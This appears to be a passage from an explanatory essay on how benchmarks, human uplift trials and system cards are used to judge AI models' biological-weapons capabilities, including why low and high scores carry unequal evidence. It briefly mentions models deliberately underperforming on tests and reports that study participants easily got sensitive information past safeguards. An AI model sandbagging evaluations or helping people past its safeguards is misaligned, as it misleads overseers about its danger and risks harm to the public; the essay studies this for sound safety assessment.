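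Speed is a strong practical reason to use benchmarks. According to METR, whose account comes from a member of the Hong trial's team, the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out during it. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark can be ready for each model release, so METR's account proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean.

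The forecasts for the Hong trial show how easily people can misjudge this. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people with only the internet and 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the result and each other's estimates. The forecasters also associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

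Benchmarks are easier to defend as early warnings than as estimates of danger. If a company waits for a trial to show that a model is dangerous, the model may already have been in use for months, and effective safeguards take time to build. But if every new model sets off the warning, the company can't use it to decide which ones need further precautions.

### Why low and high scores count differently

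A low score can be good evidence against a capability, while a high score may be only weak evidence for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would substantially help novices in the laboratory. A model that would help has a 95% chance of outscoring experts on a virology test, but one that wouldn't still has a 70% chance, because helping takes more than answering questions well. Outscoring the experts would then raise the 20% to only about 25%, while failing to outscore them would lower it to 4%.

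| Result | Chance that the model would substantially help |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| Outscores the experts | 25% |
| Fails to outscore them | 4% |

Most unhelpful models would also score high, so the high score barely changes the estimate. The low score cuts the estimate to a fifth because a helpful model would rarely do badly. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why benchmarks were more useful to companies when models still scored below experts.

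A low score loses most of this value if the tester didn't bring out the model's full ability. Suppose that, with poor testing, a model that could help substantially has a 50% chance of a low score and one that couldn't has a 65% chance. A low score then reduces the probability that the model could help substantially only from 20% to 16%.

A model can score below its ability because it refuses, lacks tools, has too little time to reason or deliberately underperforms. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored the models' refusals as zero. That is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get, but a low score caused by refusals would be poor evidence of what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Nearly 90% of the participants who used models in that study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. SecureBio's practice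 of switching off filters and excluding refusals is therefore better for estimating a model's ability.

A user trial can also underestimate a capability, because it measures the participants' skill with models as well as the models. METR's account suggests that people may improve with practice and that outside developers may build tools that make the same model more useful. A trial in a well-equipped laboratory can overestimate a capability, since someone working in secret would first have to obtain the equipment.

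### How a system card weighs the evidence

The biology results for Claude Mythos Preview show why a company needs more than one kind of test. The figures below come from the same outside summary of the model's system card.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 57.4%, in a range of about 40% to 57% across models |
| Long written virology tasks | 0.79 to 1.00 across models |
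| Trial with experts | 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Predicting what a biological sequence does | above the 75th percentile of top US specialists, but not consistently at the 90th |

The long virology tasks can't distinguish between the strongest models because some scores are already at the maximum. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview only matched or slightly exceeded earlier models. The trial with experts showed a clearer improvement over Opus 4.6. It measured how good a plan people could produce with the model, which is closer to the concern. Someone relying only on the two virology benchmarks could easily have concluded that little had changed.

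In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic treats the model as capable of substantial help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with new ones. It gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8, partly because it judged that the risk was no higher than for Claude Mythos 5.

Using test scores to compare a new model with an earlier one is sensible, because comparing their capabilities is easier than estimating how dangerous either is. However, any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Anthropic had also decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.
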